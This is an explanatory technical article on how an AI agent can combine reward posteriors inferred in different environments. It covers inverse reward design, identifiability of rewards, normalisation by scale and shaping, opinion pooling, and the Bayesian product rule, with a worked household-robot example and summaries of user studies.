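# How an AI should merge reward beliefs learned from different environments

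## Reward beliefs and why environments disagree

A reward function is a rule that scores states of the world, or whole courses of action. An artificial agent with one picks the behaviour it expects to score highest. Good reward functions are hard to write by hand, so a branch of AI research called reward learning tries to infer them from what people do, choose and write. Its oldest form, inverse reinforcement learning, goes back to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell, though control engineers had studied essentially the same problem since the 1960s. Some of these methods return a single best guess, while others return a probability distribution over possible reward functions, called a reward posterior, which also records how unsure the agent should be.

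An agent that learns in several settings, or from several people, ends up with several reward posteriors, and it must merge them into one before it can act somewhere new. Merging them is partly a problem of reward inference and partly one of opinion pooling, an older field in statistics and philosophy that studies how to combine the probabilities of several experts.

### Environments, policies and features

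Researchers usually model an environment as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. ("Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history doesn't affect these probabilities.) The process also includes a reward function and usually a time horizon. In reward learning, the reward function is unknown, and "environment" means the rest of the process. For a self-driving car on a dry test track, the state covers the car's position and speed and the colour of the traffic lights, the actions are steering, accelerating and braking, and the probabilities describe how the car responds and when the lights change.

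A policy is a rule that assigns every state an action, or a probability for each action. For example, "Brake for amber unless the junction is less than ten metres away" could be part of a driving policy.

Most work on reward inference assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a state. With features f(s) and weights θ, the reward of state s is θ·f(s). Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the example of highway driving, with features such as whether the car has just hit another car and whether it is in the middle lane. They remarked that they could drive competently but could not confidently write down the weights for driving well.

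The same paper defines the feature expectations of a policy: how much of each feature the policy collects on average over a run. (Abbeel and Ng also count later steps for less, by a discount factor, which makes no difference to the idea.) Because the reward is a weighted sum, the average total reward of a policy π is simply

θ·F(π),

where F(π) is the vector of feature expectations. Two policies with the same feature expectations are therefore worth the same under every reward of this form.

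Suppose the test track has two features that matter, minutes of travel and hard stops. A brisk policy takes 10 minutes and makes an average of 4 hard stops, depending on the traffic lights. A smooth policy takes 14 minutes and makes none. Their feature expectations are (10, 4) and (14, 0). For a passenger who loses one point per minute and two per hard stop, θ = (−1, −2), so the brisk policy scores −18 and the smooth one −14. For a passenger who does not mind hard stops, θ = (−1, 0), and the brisk policy scores higher, −10 to −14.

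### From evidence to a reward posterior

Bayesian reward inference starts from a prior P(θ), the agent's probabilities for the possible rewards before any evidence. It adds a likelihood P(D | θ), the probability that a person with true reward θ would have produced the evidence D. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(θ | D) = P(D | θ) P(θ) / P(D).

The denominator only makes the probabilities sum to one. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) credits Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir with the first method of this kind, in 2007. The paper gives two reasons for wanting a whole distribution over rewards: several rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well even with unlimited demonstrations, and in practice there are few demonstrations. Computation has long been the main obstacle. The paper's own method is the first Bayesian method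 to learn from raw pixels, which it does on two Atari games.

Everything specific to people sits in the likelihood. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, supplied one for a kind of evidence that engineers had until then taken literally, the reward function that a designer writes down. They call it a proxy reward, and they treat it as an observation about what the designer wants, made in the environment the designer had in mind. Their assumption is that the designer is more likely to write a given proxy the better the behaviour it produces there, judged by the true reward. With θ̃ for the proxy's weights and M for the training environment, the observation model is

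P(θ̃ | θ, M) = exp(β θ·F(θ̃)) / Z(θ).

F(θ̃) is the feature expectations of a robot that optimises the proxy in M, so θ·F(θ̃) is the true return from optimising the proxy. β measures how good the designer is at writing proxies. When β is zero, the designer writes proxies at random, and when it is large, the designer almost always writes one of the best. Z(θ) is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written.

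Suppose the designer chooses between two proxies for the test track, one that makes the car drive briskly and one that makes it drive smoothly, and β is 0.5. If the passenger minds hard stops, the smooth proxy brings 4 points more, so the designer is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to choose it, which makes its probability 0.88. If the passenger does not mind, the brisk proxy brings 4 points more, and the smooth proxy has probability 0.12. A robot that starts at even odds and receives the smooth proxy ends up 88% confident that hard stops matter. This inference depends only on how the proxy makes the car drive on the track, not on the number the designer typed in for hard stops.

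Z has two terms when there are two proxies, but with a continuous range of weights it becomes an integral, and each point of that integral requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated the integral by sampling proxies or by summing over trajectories (sequences of states and actions). The second approximation treats the designer as if they had given β demonstrations of the behaviour the proxy produces, so a written reward interpreted this way is close to a demonstration.

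Some evidence suggests that people write rewards the way the model supposes. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid world, where the agent must keep itself fed but can eat only when it is not thirsty. Just over half of the experts (53%) wrote a reward whose best policy was not the one they intended. The experts tended to score each situation by how good it looked, but a learning algorithm adds up the scores over time. If the reward for not being thirsty is too high, the agent does best by standing at the water and drinking. The study is small, but the task is also simple, which if anything makes the error rate more striking.

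Demonstrations and comparisons can be modelled in the same way. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes each kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, where the probability that the person chooses an option rises exponentially with its reward. In a comparison, the options are the two trajectories shown. In a demonstration, they are all the trajectories the person could have produced, and the robot has to assume what those were. In one of the paper's examples, a robot crosses a room with a rug. If a person prefers the path around the rug to the path across it, and both paths reach the goal, the robot learns about the rug but not the goal. A demonstration also gives information about the goal, because some of the alternative trajectories never reach it.

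### Why the posteriors differ

Two environments can lead to quite different posteriors even if all the evidence comes from one person with one fixed reward. The simplest cause is that an environment gives evidence only about the features it contains. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, mention a designer who writes a car's reward in clear weather and so never specifies that the car should slow down on a wet road. Suppose the test track had a third feature, seconds of fast driving on wet asphalt. The track is dry, so this feature is zero under both the brisk and the smooth policy, and the likelihood is the same whether the passenger dreads skidding or enjoys it. Unless the prior already tied that feature's weight to the others, the weight's posterior equals its prior. The lava in the grid-world experiments of Hadfield-Menell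 and colleagues is a similar gap. Ratner and colleagues regard such gaps as normal, since no single test drive covers every kind of weather, traffic and road.

Even when a feature is present in an environment, it affects the posterior only if the available courses of action differ in it. If every possible drive on a rainy track included the same thirty seconds of fast wet driving, the same constant would enter every exponent in the observation model and cancel against Z. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that adding a fixed amount of a feature to every trajectory leaves the posterior unchanged.

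*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a theorem about two environments with the same features and the same true reward. If trajectories in the second environment can differ in their features in a direction not found in the first, then some wrong reward fits all the feedback the first could yield but fails in the second. The paper illustrates this with two grid worlds that differ only in layout. Perfect feedback in one yields a reward that works in both, while perfect feedback in the other leaves open rewards that fail in the first.

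Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, quantify the same effect for demonstrations by measuring how strongly the best policy in an environment reacts to a small change in the weights. A few demonstrations are enough to estimate a weight precisely if the policy reacts strongly to it, but no number is enough if the policy does not react at all. But as Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) point out in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, it does not matter which of two rewards a robot has learned if both lead to the same behaviour in the only kitchen where it will bake. The difference begins to matter when the robot moves to a kitchen with options the first one lacked.

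Chance is a separate cause of disagreement. The designer on the test track, whose passenger does mind hard stops, still writes the brisk proxy 12% of the time. Two such designers with the same passenger in mind, working independently on identical tracks, will write opposite proxies about one time in five. One robot is then 88% sure that hard stops matter and the other is 88% sure that they do not, though neither has reasoned incorrectly. More evidence of the same kind resolves this disagreement but does not help in the wet road case.

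More evidence may also fail to help when the likelihood is wrong, which statisticians call misspecification. Suppose the robot on the test track assumes β = 2 for a designer whose real β is 0.5. A single smooth proxy makes the robot 99.97% sure that hard stops matter, but designers like this one write that proxy 12% of the time even when their passengers do not mind hard stops. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their model of the designer is relatively simple, with independent errors and no systematic bias.

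Real people can depart from such models by overlooking some of their options. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they didn't notice a cheaper, larger packet on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both infers a preference for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In their simulations, the median loss from such errors was zero, because the robot's belief about the reward often changed without changing the best route. In the worst class of cases, though, its belief shifted strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. Similarly, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that healthcare data may omit something the clinician saw, so that a sensible treatment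 looks like a poor one and the inferred reward is misleading.

How worrying this is depends on the size and shape of the error. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), treating every irrational person as noisily rational hurt inference far more than the irrationality itself did when the robot knew its type. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, constructed tiny biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also found conditions they consider reasonable under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. Better models of people should therefore usually improve inference, but a narrow posterior doesn't prove that the model behind it was sound. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly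 always eats cake. A method that learns from her words and one that learns from her choices can both be confident, even though at least one of them must have misjudged her.

### Two rooms and a third

A household robot works for one owner and considers three possible rewards. Under "speed" the owner cares only about finishing jobs quickly, under "care" only about avoiding damage, and under "both" about the two together. The robot's prior probabilities for these are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. The owner then writes one proxy reward for the kitchen and another for the workshop, and the robot works out a posterior from each, starting from the same prior both times.

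| | speed | care | both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common prior | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Kitchen posterior | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Workshop posterior | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

Dividing the kitchen posterior by the prior gives the likelihoods of the kitchen evidence under "speed", "care" and "both", in the ratio 14 : 1 : 10. For the workshop, the ratio is 1 : 14 : 10. The kitchen evidence therefore counts heavily against "care" but barely distinguishes "speed" from "both". The workshop evidence counts just as heavily against "speed" and barely distinguishes the other two.

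Several explanations would produce the same two posteriors. The owner may want both speed and care but have needed to ask for only one in each room, because the kitchen has plastic plates and a dinner deadline while the workshop has fragile half-built models and no deadline. The owner may want only speed and have tuned the workshop proxy badly. Or the owner may have slowed the robot down in the workshop because its motor was too loud, a motive that the robot's model of the owner does not include.

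Now the owner sends the robot into a third room, where nobody has written a reward and the robot often can't both hurry and be gentle. What probabilities should it give to "speed", "care" and "both" as it goes in?

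## Making the beliefs comparable before merging

The right way to merge two posteriors depends on how they came about, so the table alone does not settle it. Four questions need answers first. Is there one true reward, or does each source have its own? Did the sources use the same or separate evidence? Is the model that turned each piece of evidence into a posterior trustworthy? And could anyone gain by misreporting?

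### How the answers decide the rule

If a robot has one owner with one reward, the merged belief should be as accurate as possible about that reward. If a cook and a carpenter share the robot and want different things, there is no single reward, and the merged belief can only represent both people fairly. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, call accuracy an epistemic aim and fair representation a procedural one. The aims conflict when one source is more reliable than another, because accuracy is a reason to give that source more influence, while fairness may require equal influence. Dietrich and List argue that the linear pool, a weighted average of the probabilities, has a procedural justification but no epistemic one, even when the weights reflect competence.

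For accuracy, the choice of merging rule depends on whether the sources share their information. Suppose two sources both start at even odds and both end up 90% sure that the owner wants care. If they read the same note from the owner, the merged belief should stay at 90%. The geometric pool, a weighted geometric average rescaled to sum to one, keeps it there. If they read different notes with independent errors, each note multiplies the odds by nine, so together the notes raise the odds to 81 to 1, or almost 99%. The product rule gives this answer by multiplying the posteriors, dividing out the extra copy of the common prior, and rescaling. Dietrich and List mostly set aside cases where the sources' information partly overlaps, though these are probably common in practice.

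Multiplying also assumes that each likelihood is right. If the owner slowed the robot down because its motor was loud, but the robot inferred that the owner wanted it to be careful, the product rule gives that mistake full weight. A robot that doubts its models needs a rule that leaves it less certain. A different problem is that designers may misreport their beliefs. A designer who wants the robot to hurry and knows that it averages reports has a reason to claim 99% confidence in "speed" when their actual confidence is 70%.

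In the two-room example, one owner wrote the two proxies separately and has nothing to gain by deceiving the robot. This suggests multiplying the two posteriors, as long as the robot trusts its model of how the owner writes rewards. But the posteriors must also be about the same quantity.

### Different rewards, the same behaviour

The household robot has only three named rewards to consider. A robot that infers numerical reward functions has a harder task, because many functions produce the same behaviour and two sources may yield different ones.

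Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. Neither does adding the same number to every step, provided that the robot cannot affect how many steps there are. (If it can end the job early, a bonus of one point per step is a reason to dawdle.) A less obvious change is potential shaping, which assigns each state a score Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the robot for changes in that score:

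R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here R(s, a, s′) is the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a, and γ is the discount factor. The designer of a kitchen environment might add reward for moving towards the sink and subtract it for moving away. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, so they change every policy's total by the same amount. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

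*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes another change, S′-redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible next states without altering the action's average reward. Suppose that crossing a wet floor ends in a slip one time in ten. Taking away 10 points for each slip then gives the same average reward as taking away 1 point for each crossing.

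These changes are all there is, at least within one environment. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, cite a theorem that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution. (Adding a constant counts as shaping with the same potential everywhere.)

The equivalence holds in only one environment, which matters for merging. On a floor where the robot slips half the time, the fine for slipping deducts an average of 5 points per crossing, while the flat charge still deducts 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities of two environments differ, a reward that fits the first perfectly can have any average value in the second. This result requires rewards that depend on the next state. S′-redistribution is impossible if the reward depends only on the current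 state and action, as it does in most feature-based models.

### What the evidence can pin down

How much ambiguity remains depends on the kind of evidence. Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to the reward would go unnoticed even with unlimited data from one environment. Four of their results are:

| Evidence | Changes to the reward that it cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour, including every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
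| Noisily rational behaviour, with known β | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of pieces of behaviour, with known β | Changes to the reward of impossible transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of pieces of behaviour | The same, plus positive scaling; in some environments, more |

Noisy comparisons provide more information than error-free ones because people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. The error rate shows how much better one option is, but only if the model of the errors is right.

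The noise level also sets the scale of the reward weights. In the observation model for proxy rewards, θ and β appear only as the product βθ, so doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If a robot assumes β = 1 for two designers who want the same thing, one careful and one careless, it will infer larger weights for the careful one, given enough evidence from each.

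A second environment can remove much of the remaining ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider a noisily rational person whose policy π the robot knows exactly. Every reward that fits this policy has the form

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where λ is the amount of noise, T gives the transition probabilities, the sum runs over next states s′, and v can be any function of the state. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward has 40 entries but the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers. The other 10 are the values of v, one for each state.

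Now suppose the same person acts in another environment, with different transition probabilities T̃ or a different discount factor γ̃. A single reward has to fit both policies. Cao and colleagues prove that at most one does, up to an added constant, if the environments differ enough. Their exact condition is that the equation

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′)

holds for all states and actions only when w or w̃ is constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains failures of this condition in terms of shaping. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same altered reward, then the altered reward fits everything the robot could observe in either.

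"At most one" includes the possibility that no reward fits both policies. In that case, either the person wanted different things in the two environments or the model of the person is wrong. When two environments barely differ, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward even if the condition holds. Cao and colleagues add that the noise fixes the scale in their theorem. Kareem Amin and others had earlier assumed perfectly optimal demonstrators in several environments, and could recover the reward only up to a scale and a shift.

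### Removing shaping and scale

The remedy is to pick one representative from each family of interchangeable rewards and convert both posteriors to it. *STARC* does this in two steps. It first replaces a reward R by

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where V(s) is the total reward that some fixed policy, such as acting at random, collects on average from state s, and the expectation is over the next state S′. The result is how much the robot gains by taking action a once before following the fixed policy, compared with following that policy from the start. Shaping and S′-redistribution do not affect it. The second step divides c(R) by some measure of its size, which removes the scale.

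Because c(R) depends on the transition probabilities, the robot should compute it with the probabilities of the room it is about to enter. If it used the kitchen's, it would treat the penalty for slipping and the flat penalty for crossing as the same reward, and would lose the distinction before reaching a wetter floor.

In the 2023 experiments for *STARC*, the distance between two rewards standardised in this way predicted fairly well how much true reward an agent loses by optimising the wrong one. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation was 0.86. EPIC, a measure from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020), removes shaping and scale but not S′-redistribution, and its correlation was 0.78. The results also depended on the norms used to measure size. With a different pair of norms, the correlation for EPIC's method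 fell from 0.78 to 0.05.

Scale deserves the most attention because a designer's arbitrary choice of units can decide the outcome of a merger. Suppose one designer's weights for speed and care are (10, 0) and another's are (0, 1). In a new room, the robot can hurry, with feature expectations (1, 0), work gently, with (0, 1), or take a middle course, with (0.8, 0.8). The average of the two weight vectors is (5, 0.5), which gives hurrying 5 points, the middle course 4.4 and gentle work 0.5, so the robot hurries. If the first designer had written (1, 0), which produces the same behaviour in that designer's own environment, the average would have been (0.5, 0.5). The robot would then have taken the middle course, which scores 0.8 while the other two options score 0.5 each.

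Averaging the probabilities instead of the weights doesn't help. If a robot gives each reward a probability of 50% and maximises expected reward, it scores a policy by multiplying the mean weights by the policy's feature expectations, and the mean weights are again (5, 0.5). In 2021, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested for this problem in a small simulated kitchen. One reward gave 1 point for toast, the other gave between 0.01 and 0.7 points for cake, and the robot was supposed to make dough, which both need, and then stop. The methods that combined the behaviours the two rewards produce, rather than their weights, let the toast reward overwhelm the cake reward least often.

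### Three ways to set the scale

The simplest fix is to divide each weight vector by its length, which turns (10, 0) into (1, 0). But the length depends on the units of the features. On the test track, one passenger had weights of −1 per minute and −2 per hard stop, the other had weights of −1 and 0, and each preferred their favourite policy by 4 points. Dividing by length shrinks the first passenger's preference to 1.8 points and leaves the second's at 4. If the designer records travel time in seconds instead of minutes, the two preferences become 2 and 240 points.

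Range normalisation avoids this by dividing each reward by max J − min J, the difference in expected total reward between the best and worst policies. *STARC* proves that this difference is a valid measure of a reward's size once the first step has removed shaping. With only the brisk and smooth policies available, both passengers' rewards have a range of 4, so after division they count equally, whether the designer uses minutes or seconds.

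The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed the same rule for weighing moral theories. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, object that it ignores everything between the extremes. They imagine Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose best and worst outcomes involve ten billion lives, and 1% confident in an absolute ban on lying. Giving both theories equal ranges makes one lie as bad under the ban as ten billion lives of agony under utilitarianism, so Sophie may not lie even to save her family from a murderer at the door.

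The paper tentatively favours giving every theory the same variance across the options. Suppose a robot can choose among 100 policies. One reward gives 0 to half of them and 1 to the other half, while another gives 0 to one policy, 1 to another and roughly 0.5 to the remaining 98. Both rewards have a range of 1, but their standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.07, so variance normalisation makes the second count about seven times as much relative to the first as range normalisation does. The paper offers two formal definitions of giving theories "equal say" and derives variance normalisation from reasonable axioms under both, but range normalisation under only one.

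A drawback of variance normalisation is that someone must decide how much each option counts. Suppose the robot can hurry, work gently or do nothing, and one reward gives a point for hurrying while the other gives a point for gentle work. The two rewards have equal variance, so they count equally. If the programmer lists hurrying clockwise round the table and hurrying anticlockwise as separate policies, the reward for gentle work counts 15% more than the reward for hurrying, though nothing of substance has changed. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a blog post about earlier joint work with the same three philosophers, raises this objection. Such duplicates don't affect range normalisation, which did best on the post's list of formal properties, although the post questions why the worst possible policy should matter. According to the post, every method it considers leaves some incentive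 to lie.

A robot's list of policies often reflects arbitrary programming choices, so range normalisation looks like the safer default, except when one reward, like the ban on lying, has only two levels for nearly everything. Whichever measure the designers choose, they should set the scale once for all the rooms where the robot may work. MacAskill and colleagues show that recalculating the scale for each decision can lead to choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Recalculating also makes it impossible for some decisions to matter more than others under the same reward.

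When one owner has one reward and the robot trusts its values of β, the robot should not normalise, because the scale then carries information about how much is at stake. Different people's scales may not be comparable.

### Changing the parameters

When the possible rewards form a finite list, each has a probability, and relabelling them changes nothing. With continuous weights, a posterior is a density, which depends on the variable that describes the weights. One designer may describe a penalty by its size θ and another by its square or its logarithm. If φ is the new variable, a density p(θ) becomes

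p(θ) · J, where J = |dθ/dφ|.

The factor J, called the Jacobian, corrects for the stretching of the scale. With several weights, it is the absolute value of a determinant. A merging rule should give the same result whether the robot changes variables before or after merging, so the merged result should contain exactly one factor of J.

Take K posteriors p₁, …, p_K, and weights w₁, …, w_K that sum to one. For the linear pool,

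Σ wᵢ (pᵢ J) = J Σ wᵢ pᵢ,

so the rule passes. For the geometric pool,

∏ (pᵢ J)^wᵢ = J^(Σwᵢ) ∏ pᵢ^wᵢ = J ∏ pᵢ^wᵢ,

and it passes because the weights sum to one. A bare product of the densities gives

∏ (pᵢ J) = J^K ∏ pᵢ,

which has K − 1 factors of J too many. Rescaling removes them only if J is constant, as when minutes become seconds. The product rule also divides by K − 1 copies of the common prior p₀, and each copy brings its own J:

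(p₀ J)^(1−K) ∏ (pᵢ J) = J p₀^(1−K) ∏ pᵢ.

*Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) states the rule in this form. It also proposes a version in which the sources can have any weights and the prior is raised to the power 1 − Σwᵢ. This version also passes because all the exponents still sum to one.

Suppose a penalty θ lies between 0 and 1, the common prior is uniform, and two sources each give the posterior density 2θ, under which the penalty has a 0.25 probability of being below one half. Multiplying the two densities and rescaling gives 3θ², which lowers that probability to 0.125. If the penalty is instead described by φ = θ², both posteriors become uniform in φ, so their product is uniform too and the probability is 0.25 again. Dividing the product by the prior, which is 1/(2√φ) in the new variable, and rescaling brings the probability back to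 0.125.

This division works only if the sources started from the same prior. Two sources can both call their prior uniform and still have different priors, because a uniform prior over θ is not uniform over θ². If the priors differ, the robot should divide each posterior by its own prior to recover the likelihood, multiply the likelihoods together, and then apply one agreed prior. Likelihoods are not densities over θ, so they need no Jacobian when the parameterization changes.

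Unlike a one-to-one change of variables, discarding the scale of a reward sends (10, 0) and (1, 0) to the same point, so the robot has to add up the probability of all the rewards that land there. Dietrich and List describe results from the early 1980s which imply that, among rules that preserve unanimous beliefs, only the linear pool always gives the same answer whether the robot discards the scale before or after merging. With the product rule, the order matters. If both sources measure reward in the same unit, the robot should multiply the posteriors before discarding the scale, since the sources' agreement or disagreement about the scale is evidence. If each source has its own unknown unit, the robot should discard the scale from each posterior before multiplying.

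## Multiplying the evidence when each environment adds something new

If several posteriors are about the same reward, start from the same prior and rest on conditionally independent evidence, Bayes' rule fully determines the merged posterior, and nobody has to choose weights. Conditional independence means that if the robot already knew what the owner wants, reading the kitchen proxy would not help it predict the workshop proxy. The two proxies may still resemble each other, but only because both depend on what the owner wants.

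### Deriving the product rule

Let p₀(θ) be the common prior, D₁, …, Dₙ the evidence from n sources, and pᵢ(θ) the posterior that source i computes from Dᵢ alone. Under conditional independence, the likelihood of all the evidence is the product of the separate likelihoods, so a robot that had all of it would believe

p(θ) ∝ p₀(θ) · P(D₁ | θ) ⋯ P(Dₙ | θ),

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling". Bayes' rule for a single source, rearranged, gives P(Dᵢ | θ) ∝ pᵢ(θ) / p₀(θ). Substituting this n times leaves one p₀ above the line and n below it:

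p(θ) ∝ p₁(θ) ⋯ pₙ(θ) / p₀(θ)ⁿ⁻¹.

Dietrich (2010), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, derived this rule for groups of people such as juries, and pointed out that the formula doesn't include the evidence itself. A juror may be unable to describe what was suspicious about the defendant's smile, but the group needs only the juror's probabilities before and after seeing it. Similarly, a robot can merge posteriors from two rooms after deleting the recordings they came from. The result also doesn't depend on which source made which observation.

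For the two-room example, the calculation is:

| | speed | care | both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen × workshop | 0.0350 | 0.0350 | 0.0625 |
| Divided by the common prior | 0.0875 | 0.0875 | 0.3125 |
| Rescaled to sum to one | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.64 |

The robot should enter the third room 64% confident that the owner wants both speed and care, even though the kitchen favoured "speed", the workshop favoured "care", and each gave "both" a probability of only 0.25. The kitchen's evidence counts heavily against "care" and the workshop's against "speed", but neither counts much against "both". Multiplying the two sets of likelihoods gives a ratio of 14 : 14 : 100 for "speed", "care" and "both".

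Without the division by the prior, "both" would get only 0.47, because the robot would count the low prior probability of "both" twice. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, tested this mistake in a simulated betting game about yes-or-no questions with a prior of 0.3. A bettor who skipped the division had a growth rate about 16% lower than one who used the correct probabilities. The paper lists three conditions under which the product rule is exact: the evidence is conditionally independent, the prior is common, and each source is calibrated, meaning that events it gives an 80% probability happen 80% of the time.

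### When agreement should raise confidence

When two sources agree, the robot can be more confident than it would be with either one alone. If both sources give (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), the product rule gives (0.75, 0.08, 0.17). Each source's evidence raised the probability of "speed" from 0.40 to 0.60, so a robot with both pieces of evidence has more reason to believe in "speed" than a robot with one.

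This amplification depends on the prior, as Dietrich shows with a yes-or-no question. Suppose two people both end up at 0.75. If they started at 0.50, both found supporting evidence, and the merged probability is 0.90. If they started at 0.75, neither learned anything relevant, and the merged probability stays at 0.75. If they started at 0.90, both found evidence against the hypothesis, and the merged probability falls to 0.50. The merged probability therefore can't be calculated from the two reports alone, and a rule that always preserves unanimous beliefs will be wrong whenever the sources hold separate evidence.

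Razo and Cohen (2026), in *Dual Boundary Condition Inference*, trace the disagreement about amplification to two views of what an input is. If inputs are factors, such as likelihoods, one that adds nothing is flat, and multiplying by it leaves the other input unchanged. An input that adds nothing can instead be a repeated opinion, if inputs are treated as opinions. Two equally weighted opinions should each have an exponent of 1/2, so that combining two identical opinions returns the same opinion. A reward posterior divided by its prior is a factor in this sense, but only if its evidence does not duplicate another source's.

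### One proxy per environment

Designers usually tune one reward function until it works in every training environment, but a change that fixes behaviour in one environment often breaks it in another. Ratner and colleagues proposed independent reward design, in which the designer writes a separate proxy reward for each environment and the robot infers the common reward that they all approximate.

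The robot interprets each proxy using essentially the likelihood from inverse reward design, applied to the environment the designer wrote that proxy for. Ratner and colleagues assume that the designer writes each proxy based only on the true reward and the current environment. This makes the proxies conditionally independent given the true reward and the environments, so the robot multiplies the likelihoods together and then multiplies by the prior once. Computing one posterior per environment and merging them with the product rule would give the same answer.

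Z(θ), the sum over every proxy the designer could have written, again takes too much computation to calculate exactly. The robot cannot leave it out, because it differs from one candidate θ to the next. Without it, a θ that gave every trajectory a high score would seem to explain any proxy well. The robot therefore uses a Monte Carlo estimate. It draws random proxies, plans the best trajectory for each, and averages the exponentials of the trajectories' rewards under θ. The planned trajectories do not depend on θ, so the robot can reuse them for every candidate.

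Even with Z estimated, the robot cannot check every possible θ, so it uses the Metropolis algorithm to sample from the posterior. At each step the algorithm proposes a new θ. It always moves there if the posterior is higher, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old one. Because the algorithm uses only this ratio, the overall constant of the posterior cancels. After many steps, the values of θ it has visited form a sample from the posterior. The robot plans with the average θ of this sample, which maximises expected reward but ignores the robot's uncertainty.

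### Does it help designers?

Ratner and colleagues tested the method in 2018 with people recruited online. In the first study, 30 participants used sliders to set the weights of different terrains in five grid worlds, none of which contained every terrain. Each participant designed a separate proxy reward for each world and a single reward for all five. The researchers then measured regret, the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour, in 100 new worlds. In the second study, 60 participants did the same for a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to move around a person, a vase and a table.

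Across the two studies, separate design took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. To test whether the improvement came from the Bayesian inference rather than from splitting up the task, the researchers also inferred a posterior from the single joint reward. This lowered the regret of joint design in the grid worlds, but separate design still did significantly better, both there and with the arm.

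Three further grid-world studies, with 80 participants each, tested when separate design helps. On average, it took 25.7% less time and led to 43.6% less regret, a smaller advantage than before. The advantage was clearest when each world contained three or four of the five terrains. The two methods performed about equally with only two terrains per world, where the trade-offs were easy either way, and with all five, where the designer had to balance every terrain in every world. The reduction in regret was also not statistically significant when few rewards produced the desired path in each world, which made even a single world hard. With three, seven or nine worlds instead of five, separate design no longer saved a significant amount of time, but it still led to less regret and participants still found it easier.

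These studies are good evidence that people find it easier to write several local rewards than one global one. But the researchers showed participants the path the robot should take, whereas a real designer has to work that out. The studies also provide little evidence about whether the posterior's confidence was justified, because the robot planned with the average reward. The same person wrote all five proxies in a row, so the independence assumption was probably only approximately true.

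### One reward from several kinds of feedback

The same multiplication works when the evidence differs in kind. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combines comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops as evidence about one reward. It models the person giving comparisons and demonstrations as noisily rational. In its model of ratings, a trajectory gets a higher grade each time its reward, plus some noise, passes another threshold. In its model of stops, the person is more likely to intervene the more reward the robot has recently lost through poor actions.

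A neural network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward of each state and action. Training adjusts the network to make all the feedback probable while keeping the rewards close to the prior. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, each kind of feedback contributes one term to the training objective. How many comparisons a demonstration is worth then depends on the noise level assumed for each kind of feedback, not on a separately chosen weight.

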